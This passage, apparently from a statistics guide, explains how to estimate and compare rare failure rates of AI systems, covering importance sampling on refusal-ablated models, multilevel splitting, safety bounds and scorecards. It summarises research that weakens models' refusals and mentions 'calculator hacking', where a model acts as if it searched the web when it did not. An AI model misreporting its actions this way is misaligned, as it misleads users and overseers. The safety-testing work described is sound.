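This is the *rule of three*. With 10,000 failure-free cases, the limit is 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 cases. A could therefore fail once in 3,400 cases and B once in a million, or the reverse. For a company that handles a million cases a year, that is the difference between about 300 failures and one, and the test gives no hint which system is which. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end, so its limit is about 3.7/n.)

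Testers shouldn't rank systems by these limits. If A passes 10,000 cases and B passes 50,000, B's limit is one-fifth of A's, but only because B was tested on more cases. B's developer could get that lower limit by adding 40,000 easy cases to the first 10,000.

The limit is also too low if the cases are related. In the earlier example, where 10,000 repeated runs were equivalent to about 1,800 independent cases, the correct limit would be about 0.17% instead of 0.03%. It would be higher still if the judge missed some failures.

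Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million failure-free cases. Even a system with half that failure rate would fail at least once in three million cases 78% of the time.

### 275 million miles

Road deaths are a well-known example, because even human drivers cause very few per mile. In 2016 RAND, a US research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3/275 million is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US rate at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

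Each death raises the distance required. This table extends the calculation, treating each death as a separate crash:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |

An operator with 100 million miles and no deaths can claim only that its death rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly three times the human rate. The operator must also decide in advance whether to count a death when another driver hits its stationary car.

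Comparing two driverless fleets takes much longer. The fleets don't meet the same situations, so the comparison isn't paired. If one fleet matched the human death rate and the other had half that rate, the testers would need to record about 70 deaths across both fleets for an 80% chance of a significant result. Each fleet would have to drive about 4.3 billion miles to reach that total.

Analysts can count injuries instead of deaths. Injuries are far more common, so this gives a quicker answer, but it only shows which fleet injures fewer people. A fleet that avoids minor collisions in city traffic could still be worse at high speed, where crashes are more often fatal.

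### What a prior adds

Testers usually know something about a system before the test, such as how its predecessor performed. Bayesian statistics combines this *prior* information with the results. In a simple version, the testers express the prior as if they had already seen a failures in b cases. If the system then fails k times in n new cases, then

estimated failure rate = (a + k)/(b + n)

Suppose two analysts disagree about the developers. The first trusts A's developer, and starts with one failure in 10,000 cases for A and one in 1,000 for B. The second trusts B's developer and starts with the opposite figures. These are their estimates, in failures per 100,000 cases:

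| | First analyst: A / B | Second analyst: A / B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the test | 10 / 100 | 100 / 10 |
| Both pass 10,000 cases | 5 / 9.1 | 9.1 / 5 |
| A fails once, B never | 10 / 9.1 | 18.2 / 5 |

Two clean records narrow the gap between the systems from tenfold to less than twofold, but each analyst still prefers the same system as before, so the ranking still depends on the prior. A single failure by A would make both analysts prefer B, though the first only narrowly.

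Using the same prior for both systems gives them the same estimated failure rate, but that rate depends on the prior chosen. The *Jeffreys prior*, a common neutral choice, has the same effect as adding half a failure in one extra case and gives an estimate of 5 failures per 100,000 cases. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, has the same effect as adding one failure in two extra cases and gives 10.

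Priors are most useful when they come from data, such as a predecessor's failures on similar cases. But the developer has presumably changed the system to remove those failures, and no formula can determine how much of the old record still applies. Testers who use a prior should therefore also show the ranking under at least one other prior.

### Importance sampling

Instead of waiting for a rare failure, testers can make it common and then correct for having done so. *Importance sampling* does this by drawing replies from an altered version of the system that fails more often. It resembles the weighting of an enriched sample, except that the testers enrich the replies instead of the cases. If p(x) is the probability that the real system gives reply x, q(x) is the probability that the altered version gives it, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then after k replies

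estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

For example, suppose a chatbot gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and an altered version gives that reply half the time. In 500 attempts, the altered version gives it about 250 times. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the chatbot's true rate. If the testers made 500 attempts on the original chatbot instead, they would see no failures about 95% of the time.

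Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this to five open models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They made an unsafe version of each model by finding and partly removing the direction in its activations that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. They also mixed the unsafe version with the original, or switched back to the original partway through a reply, to keep the two versions similar enough for the weights to work.

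Their main test used 313 harmful requests without any *jailbreak*, a trick for getting round a model's refusals. They first sampled 10,000 replies to each request from the unaltered models. The table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful reply, first when each model gave only its most likely reply and then in the 10,000 samples:

| Model | Most likely reply | At least once in 10,000 |
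|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of attempts can also change the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen when each model had only a few attempts per request, but more after about 1,000 attempts. A buyer might therefore choose Llama if its users try once and Qwen if they can try thousands of times.

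Angell and colleagues then estimated the harm rate for each request from 1,000 replies by the altered models. For most requests the estimate was close to the rate in the 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000.

This comparison doesn't test the smallest estimates, because it leaves out every request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 samples. For those requests, the rule of three shows only that the rate is below about one in 3,300. For one question, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's harm rate at five in a trillion. That estimate may be right, but checking it by plain sampling would take trillions of replies.

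It would also be a poor guide to what users will see. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword that question 25 times, the estimate for the worst version was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. The high estimates do seem informative. For each of 100 requests, they drew 100 ordinary replies from Llama 3.1 8B to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The original produced at least one harmful reply for 11% of requests, and the rewording did for 61%.

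The method requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial systems. It also handles one request at a time, but a company needs to know the failure rate over all the requests its customers will make.

### Multilevel splitting

Another approach breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If s measures how close a run has come to failure, and L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K are rising thresholds, with failure at the last one, then

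P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is *multilevel splitting*.

Suppose an agent deletes a database only after it opens the administrator's console, types a delete command and confirms it. The testers start 1,000 runs, and ten reach the console. They copy those ten states to start 1,000 new runs from the console, and ten of these type the command. They copy those ten states to start another 1,000 runs, and ten confirm. The estimate from these 3,000 runs is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Plain sampling would take about ten million runs to produce ten deletions. But if the agent can also delete the database through a script without opening the console, the estimate will omit those deletions unless the testers' measure of how close a run is to a deletion allows for them.

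*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapted splitting to small language models with one, two or four layers. It used an artificial "failure", in which a model's top choice for the next *token* (a word or part of a word) after random input text was a particular target. Earlier researchers had run each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to obtain reference rates, and Parulekar and Liu chose targets with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The lowest reference rates are imprecise. An event with a rate of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the standard error is nearly half the rate.

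Text is hard to push gradually towards a failure, so the method works on the model's internal activations. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations, keeps the roughly 40% closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of those, and repeats. Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds.

They compared splitting with two forms of importance sampling and with a shortcut called *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD). QLD divides each set of activations into the part that favours the target and everything else, then recombines parts from different inputs. This produces 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 inputs, but QLD assumes the two parts are independent, and they may not be.

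The importance-sampling methods in this test had to find the rare inputs themselves, and for the rarest targets they often found none and estimated zero. QLD's estimates were usually too high. Splitting's estimates were centred closer to the true rates, but their errors varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation between a factor of 5 and a factor of more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds with splitting, 72 and 132 seconds with the importance-sampling methods, and 1.3 seconds with QLD.

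The best method therefore depends on how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate p of a true rate q with the penalty

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)/t^α dt, from t = q to t = p

where a larger α punishes low estimates more heavily. (They also add a small constant to t in the denominator so that an estimate of zero gets a finite penalty.) Without that constant, the penalties are as follows:

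| Estimate | Penalty with α = 1.5 | Penalty with α = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

With α = 2, one estimate that is 1,000 times too low costs as much as about 168 that are 1,000 times too high. The average penalties in the experiment show the effect:

| Model | α = 1.5: splitting / QLD | α = 2: splitting / QLD |
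|---|---:|---:|
| 1 layer | 17 / 67 | 670 / 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 / 54 | 20,500 / 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 / 47 | 4,547 / 857 |

Splitting does better when overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, and QLD does better when underestimates are more harmful. But a method that usually overestimates failure rates can still distort a comparison between systems, because it may overestimate one system's rate more than the other's.

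Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates don't certify a model as safe. The experiment also used models far smaller than commercial ones and random text instead of real requests, so it is much better evidence about the methods' weaknesses than about their accuracy on a modern chatbot.

### A lower limit with a guarantee

Estimates from importance sampling and splitting could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower limit on the true rate, which holds as long as the program or person labelling the replies is right.

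A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so testers can calculate the exact probability of any particular reply. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts, and one in 50 of those replies goes straight on to a forbidden instruction. The probability of a harmful reply is then at least 1 in 50,000, regardless of what the model's other replies contain. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible replies for harmful ones, using the model's activations to decide where to look first, and add up their probabilities. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, which remains valid but becomes less useful if the search misses many harmful replies.

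In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed the search to generate 1,000 tokens. At a common randomness setting, the search established a lower limit of one in 2.4 million on the probability of a harmful reply. With the same budget, plain sampling found no harmful replies and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on that probability. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower limit was about one in 44 trillion and the upper limit was 26%.

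The true rate can be anywhere in these wide ranges. The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 70 short replies from Llama and a dozen from Phi-4. The ranges also carry a weaker guarantee, since about 5% of such ranges will miss the true rate.

A lower limit on a system's failure rate can prove that the system is dangerous, but not that it is safe. To show that B is safer than A on a given request, testers would need an upper limit for B that is below A's lower limit. If A's lower limit were one in 2.4 million, B would have to give about 8.7 million replies without a failure. Comparing the two lower limits wouldn't help, since A's may be higher only because the search worked better on A.

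### Extrapolating from the worst requests

The methods so far mostly concern how often a system fails on a given request or kind of input. A company also needs to know what will happen when many more people send many more requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from the requests in a small test that came closest to causing a failure.

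They first measure each request's chance of producing the failure, even if it didn't do so in the test. If Q(n) is that chance for the worst request in n, they assume that

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−d)

where c and d are constants that they fit to the ten worst requests. For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a one in 100 million chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst in 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a one in ten chance.

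Small measurement errors can change the forecast a lot. If the second measurement had been one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been one in 27 instead of one in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two versions of Claude and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. To save computing, they mostly measured the chance that a model would give one particular harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer.

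The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

One experiment comes close to ranking two systems. Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models would write the more dangerous request if a tester spent the same amount on each. In 223 comparisons, the forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This accuracy is useful for deciding where to spend a testing budget, but it would be a weak basis for choosing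 between A and B, whose failure rates differ by a factor of three.

The requests in the small test and the larger set came from the same source, so the experiment shows only how well the method forecasts failures over a larger number of similar requests. It did not test forecasts of real use, where users may ask for different things and people trying to misuse a system will change their approach when it refuses.

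### Forecasts checked against real use

A better check compares forecasts with what happens after release. OpenAI has done this for the method it used on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the method's forecasts with real traffic for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The same AI grader labelled the simulated and real replies, so the study tests how well OpenAI can predict the grader's verdicts, including its mistakes.

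The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were nearly prospective. The researchers registered their hypotheses and froze the forecasts before they looked at the rates in real traffic. But OpenAI improved the software after the model's release, and the forecasts included that improvement, so the company couldn't have used them to decide whether to release the model. The analyses of earlier models were retrospective.

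Over 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. But the rates often changed little from one model to the next, so a forecast of no change would often have been close too. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better overall (p = 0.66). It did better on larger changes, and was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

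A ranking depends mainly on whether the new model misbehaves more or less often than the old one. When the actual rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had a test built from difficult past conversations, the simulation was right 92% of the time and that test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

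The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

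Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and websites. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the agents' tools, with access to the original code and past tool responses. Another model then tried to tell real runs from simulated ones, and picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. This suggests that the simulations were realistic, but the experiment did not compare predicted failure rates with later ones.

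Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With the WildChat conversations, the simulation identified the better of two OpenAI models in 64% of comparisons.

This check also covers only failures that are common enough to count. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million (it would have only about a 10% chance of appearing). The papers on importance sampling, splitting, guaranteed limits and extrapolation don't compare their results with real use. The evidence from actual releases therefore supports forecasts of failures that testers can already observe, but not yet estimates of much rarer ones.

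### How a method can reverse a ranking

A method that underestimates both systems' failure rates by a factor of ten will still rank them correctly. But the ranking can be wrong if the method is more accurate for one system than the other. If a rival to GPT-5.4 had an actual calculator-hacking rate of 10 per 100,000 and OpenAI had predicted it perfectly, GPT-5.4's forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would have made it look six times better than the rival, when it would actually have been 3.5 times worse.

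Importance sampling can cause the same mistake without any obvious warning. Suppose A fails once per 10,000 attempts, always with a harmful reply that its altered version gives often. B gives one harmful reply 0.5 times per 10,000 attempts, and its altered version gives that reply often too. B gives a second harmful reply three times per 10,000 attempts, but its altered version gives it only once per 10,000. In 500 attempts with B's altered version, the testers have a 95% chance of never seeing the second reply. If they miss it, they will conclude that B fails half as often as A, when it actually fails 3.5 times as often.

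The formula is correct on average even here. In the other 5% of tests the second reply appears, usually once, and that one reply counts as three failures in 500 attempts, so B's estimated rate is about 0.6%, nearly 20 times too high. Repeating the test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because most repetitions will miss the same reply.

Parulekar and Liu found uneven performance when they tested splitting on three kinds of input text under different assumptions about how often extreme activations occur. With a bell curve, 11 of 12 estimates for one kind of text were at least 1,000 times too low, while estimates for the other two kinds were barely affected. With an assumption that allowed more extreme values, only one of the 12 was that low. If A's rare failures came from the first kind of text and B's from another, the bell curve could make A look 1,000 times safer than it was.

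The risk is even greater if testers have to use different methods for different systems, such as importance sampling for an open model and extrapolation from ordinary replies for a commercial one. Any difference between the results could then come from the methods.

Testers can check whether an estimation method's errors differ between systems A and B by first using it on a milder failure that both commit about once in 1,000 cases, and comparing the estimates with plain sampling. If the method is accurate for A but ten times too low for B, testers shouldn't use it to decide which system is safer. Passing this check is only modest evidence that the method works for a failure that occurs once in a million cases, since that failure may arise in a way unrelated to the milder one.

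## Reporting several systems on one scorecard

A *scorecard* is a table that reports each system's failures, missing results and uncertainty on the same cases. Many buyers will read only the table, so they will probably never learn what the testers left out of it.

### The columns

Suppose A and B are agents that process refund requests. A failure is severe if the agent pays a stranger. It is recoverable if the agent pays a customer twice, because most customers will send the money back. A false alarm is a genuine request that the agent holds back as fraud. With invented figures for severity and false alarms, the scorecard looks like this:

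| System | Version and test dates | Cases attempted | Missing results | Severe failures | Recoverable failures | False alarms | Failures per 10,000 (95% interval) | Failures where the rival succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.1, 2–13 March | 10,000 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 160 | 12 (6.2–21.0) | 9 |
| B | 5.0, 2–13 March | 10,000 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 400 | 4 (1.1–10.2) | 1 |

The version and dates let readers see when a result is out of date. If B's provider releases version 5.1, results for that version belong in a new row.

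A scorecard should show missing results next to failures. If the testers listed the 200 cases on which B produced no result beside the four failures, readers would know to interpret the failure count cautiously.

B fails eight fewer times than A, but it also raises 240 more false alarms, holding back 30 more genuine requests for each failure it avoids. If a clerk needs five minutes to release each request, the company pays for two and a half hours of work per failure avoided.

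Each interval describes one system alone and does not account for both systems having faced the same cases. The overlap between the intervals therefore does not show that the systems are tied, though many readers would conclude that it does. The paired test uses the last column, where the split of nine to one has a p-value of 0.021. With more than two systems, that column becomes a grid that compares each system with every other. Readers can also work out the shared failures by subtraction. A failed 12 times, nine of them alone, so B also failed on the other three.

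### What a severe failure is worth

A has 12 failures, two of them severe, and B has four, three of them severe. If a severe failure counts as much as *w* recoverable ones, A's total is 10 + 2*w* and B's is 1 + 3*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 9, and A's is higher when *w* is below 9 and lower when it is above.

A company that loses £50 on a duplicate refund and £2,000 on a payment to a stranger has a *w* of 40. Before counting false alarms, it would lose £4,500 per 10,000 requests with A and £6,050 with B, so on that basis it should prefer A.

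However, this preference depends on a single request. Suppose two of the three shared failures were severe. Then A's nine lone failures were all recoverable, and B's one lone failure was severe. The next table applies the sign-flip test to the weighted differences:

| Cost of a severe failure (*w*) | A's total | B's total | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 0.092 |
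| 3 | 16 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 28 | 28 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 50 | 61 | 1.00 |

Counting severe failures double is enough to make the difference non-significant. A larger weight makes B's one severe failure count for more without adding any observations. At a weight of 20, B's total is 11 points higher, but that one case carries 20 points and the other nine carry one each, so every combination of signs gives a gap of at least 11.

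There is still a good argument for publishing a single weighted score. A buyer has to pick one system, and any choice implies a view of how much a severe failure matters. If testers write down the weights before the test, others can criticize that view, and the testers can't later promote whichever column makes their favourite look best.

The main argument against a single score is that buyers' costs differ. A bank and a shoe shop would not agree on the weight *w*, and a score that uses the shop's weight could lead the bank to choose the wrong system. A single score also hides how little evidence there is about severe failures. On balance, testers should publish the counts and the break-even weight, here 9, so that each buyer can apply its own costs. If testers also need to name a winner, they can fix a weight in the plan and show the result at a few other weights.

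Public leaderboards often use a different kind of single number, calculated from pairwise wins. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each system *i* a strength pᵢ such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

and fits the strengths to the recorded wins, often counting a tie as half a win for each side. A and B tie on 9,990 of their 10,000 cases, so B gets 9 + 4,995 = 5,004 wins and A gets 4,996. B's estimated chance of beating A is 50.04%, which looks like a dead heat.

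Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared pairwise rankings with overall scores on three language datasets. In one experiment, they took six programs that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone, added long random strings to 5% of each program's outputs, and ranked the six spoiled versions alongside the originals. Five of the spoiled versions took the last five places when ranked by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the reference text. In the pairwise ranking, most of the spoiled versions finished only one or two places below their originals. A pairwise comparison records which output was better but not by how much, so a disastrous output counts the same as one that narrowly loses.

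Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that overall scores rank systems more reliably than pairwise comparisons do, but underestimate strong models that make rare, significant errors. That may be a fair complaint when the system drafts advertisements, but the reason to test an agent that pays refunds is to find such errors, so a pairwise ranking that barely reflects them is unsuitable. The experiments used fairly old models (the newest was Llama 2), but the weakness comes from how pairwise rankings count wins, so it should apply to newer models too.

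### Seven systems and 32 patient cases

*ClinEdge* provides a real scorecard for seven systems. Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon, led the choice of cases, which all came from real practice. Each one had to contain something that experts expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a fracture that is easy to miss or a history that contradicts the scan. The systems answered through their public websites and apps at the highest reasoning setting, once per case:

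| System | Cases passed (of 32) | 95% interval | Mean quality score (of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft Copilot | 8 | 13–42% | 2.58 |
| Sarvam 105B | 8 | 13–42% | 2.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7 | 11–39% | 2.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 11–39% | 2.33 |
| Perplexity Sonar 2 | 7 | 11–39% | 2.55 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 5 | 7–32% | 2.37 |
| DeepSeek Vision | 5 | 7–32% | 2.24 |

The quality score covers only the 21 cases with free-text answers. The other 11 were multiple-choice, and a system passed one of these only if it chose the right option and its reasoning was sound.

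All seven systems failed 11 of the cases and all seven passed one other, which leaves at most 20 cases that can separate any two systems. (The 20 cases that no more than one system passed are a different set, which includes the 11 that all seven failed.) The average agreement of 74.4% means that a typical pair of systems differed on about eight cases.

The best and worst systems had 11 discordant cases, which must have split seven to four, and the p-value was 0.55. The published totals show that every pair of systems differed on between four and 11 cases, and that no system passed more than three cases more than any other. The most lopsided split that fits both facts is four to one, so none of the 21 pairs can have a p-value below 0.375. *ClinEdge* sensibly treats the results as a narrow band of pass rates and doesn't claim a ranking.

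A column for missing results would have helped. Four of Perplexity's free-text runs broke down for technical reasons and have no quality score, but they remain in the total of 32, apparently as failures. If Perplexity had completed and passed all four, it would have had 11 passes and clearly ranked first.

The 32 cases cover only 26 different scenarios, because six scenarios appear twice, once as a multiple-choice question and once with a free-text answer. One of these six accounts for two of the 11 cases that every system failed. In 16 of the 42 comparisons between the two formats, the same system passed one version and failed the other, so whether a system passes depends partly on the question format.

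Sharma graded all 224 answers, and a panel of 19 doctors then checked the grades. This method is weaker than two separate assessments. The paper discloses that its authors may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept private.

### Using one system to check another

Shared failures matter most to a company that wants one system to catch another's mistakes. Suppose it runs both A and B on every refund request, and a clerk steps in whenever they disagree. The clerk would see all ten discordant pairs, but not the three shared failures if A and B made the same mistake each time. That would leave three failures per 10,000 requests, compared with four if the company used B alone.

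The observed rate of coinciding failures is more than 600 times the rate expected if the failures were independent, which is about one request in two million. Someone who saw only the two separate failure rates might therefore expect far more from this arrangement than it delivers.

All seven *ClinEdge* systems failed on 11 of the 32 cases, compared with about six if their failures had been unrelated. Some overlap in failures is inevitable when a test mixes easier and harder cases, even if the systems have nothing in common.

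The seven systems often gave the same wrong answer. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority chose the same wrong option, so a vote would have been wrong on all nine. On seven of those nine, at least five systems chose the same wrong option. When exactly five do, two systems picked at random will both choose it 48% of the time, and a doctor who consulted both would see them agree.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem in everyday use, because experts picked the cases to be hard for AI systems. Several of the wrong options were also answers that systems had previously given in free text, which makes systems more likely to choose the same one. Still, the results justify measuring how often systems make the same error before relying on a second system. A check that uses different evidence, such as looking up the payment in the bank's records, may be more useful than another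 model's answer.

### Twenty-one comparisons

Seven systems make 21 pairs, and comparing every pair, like searching through many subgroups, risks finding differences that are due to chance. If all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level would be 66%. The tests are not independent, because each system appears in six pairs, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would still be far above 5%.

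The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This table shows its effect on the smallest split that counts as significant:

| Plan | Comparisons | p-value needed | Smallest one-way split | Smallest split with one case the other way |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One named pair | 1 | 0.05 | 6:0 | 8:1 |
| Six rivals against the current system | 6 | 0.0083 | 8:0 | 11:1 |
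| Every pair | 21 | 0.0024 | 10:0 | 13:1 |

The nine-to-one split between A and B is therefore significant if the plan names that pair as the main comparison, but not if it is one of 21 comparisons. The correction also means the test needs more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of nine to one, the testers would need about 21 discordant pairs instead of 12, which at the example's rate means 21,000 cases instead of 12,000.

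Naming one comparison in advance requires fewer cases, but the testers may name the wrong one. If a hospital plans to compare its current program with the market leader, and a third program turns out to have the fewest failures, the hospital still needs to confirm that promising result on new cases. Comparing every candidate with the current program is often a good compromise, since a hospital mainly wants to know whether to switch. Testers can also list the comparisons in order of importance, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that is not significant. This keeps the overall error rate at 5%, but if the first comparison is inconclusive, they cannot test the rest.

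Testers also need the correction when they run only one test but choose which two systems to compare after seeing the results. *ClinEdge* does this when it compares the best system with the worst. Omitting the correction did not change the conclusion there, because the difference was not significant even without it.

### Updating the scorecard as failures arrive

A company that uses both systems every day could update the scorecard's counts whenever it verifies a new failure, but each extra look at an ordinary p-value adds to the chance of a false result. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a tester calculates the exact McNemar test after every discordant pair and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. The chance of a false result is then 5.5% within ten pairs and 10.7% within 20, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

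A betting test avoids this. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets at even odds on which system failed in each discordant pair. Suppose the tester puts three quarters of the stake on A and one quarter on B each time. The winning part doubles and the rest is lost, so the stake grows by a factor of 1.5 when only A fails and halves when only B fails. If A is no more likely than B to be the one that failed, the stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every pair and declare A worse if it reaches 20.

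After nine lone failures by A and one by B, the stake is

1.5⁹ × 0.5 = 19.2

which falls just short. Whether it reached 20 earlier depends on the order. If B's lone failure was the ninth or tenth discordant pair, the stake had already reached 25.6 after eight. If it came sooner, the stake never rose above 19.2. The ordinary test ignores the order and finds the result significant, so the freedom to look at any time has a price. The bet also works in only one direction. A tester who is equally interested in finding that B is worse could split the initial stake between two opposite bets, but would then finish with only 9.6.

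The tester has to place each bet before seeing the next result. A tester who had bet nine to one on A from the start would have finished with 39.7, but choosing those odds after seeing the results would invalidate the test.

The order in which testers enter results must not favour either system. If they confirm system A's failures within a day but take a month to confirm system B's, the scorecard will make A look worse in the meantime. They should enter a case only after verifying both systems' results on it.

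Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use bets to audit a single system. Their auditor looks for a group that makes up at least 5% of cases and on which the system's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. One bet wins if the auditor finds such a group. A second, which starts after a set number of cases, wins if the auditor keeps failing to find one. The auditor can choose each case based on the previous results, and the audit ends when either stake reaches 20.

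In a simulation with 448 science questions, Zhou and colleagues made a system worse at chemistry. Auditors who chose questions adaptively found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, who frequently passed the faulty system. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with about 15 to 25 questions.

They also tested a real program that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 judgments, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The most successful betting method adjusted its odds as it went and spread its money over several possible starting points, which helped because the auditor needed time to find the weak categories.

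Rare failures take longer to test than the errors in the simulation, where the system got between 23% and 75% of the weakened questions wrong. If only one case in 1,000 produced a discordant pair, finding even eight such pairs would take about 8,000 cases. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an auditor who searches for difficult cases learns nothing about average performance. A scorecard that includes such a search therefore needs a separate sample, with known sampling rates, to estimate failure rates.

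### Naming the vendors

A scorecard is of little use to a buyer who can't tell which product is in which row. In 2021, a US study compared seven AI systems from five companies that look for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The systems detected between 51.0% and 85.9% of the patients who needed a referral, and did worse than in the companies' own tests. At the companies' request, the researchers did not reveal which system was which.

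Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare reporting results without naming the AI systems to a trial that finds a cancer drug effective but doesn't name the drug. They want researchers to admit only companies that agree to be named in the published results, and to list every company they invited.

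They hold up as a model an English study that four of them also worked on. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies to take part in the study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), and eight did. Each system processed the same images, from about 200,000 screening appointments in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. None of the systems had trained on these images, and the companies never saw the human grades that served as the reference standard.

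This table shows the share of patients needing referral that each system missed, the share it missed among those with proliferative disease (the most severe form), and the share of patients not needing referral that it flagged:

| System | Missed, all referrals | Missed, proliferative disease | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NEC | 1.3% | 0.5% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 1.8% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 4.2% | 2.5% | 60.1% |
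| OphtAI | 10.2% | 4.2% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 12.8% | 1.3% | 44.0% |
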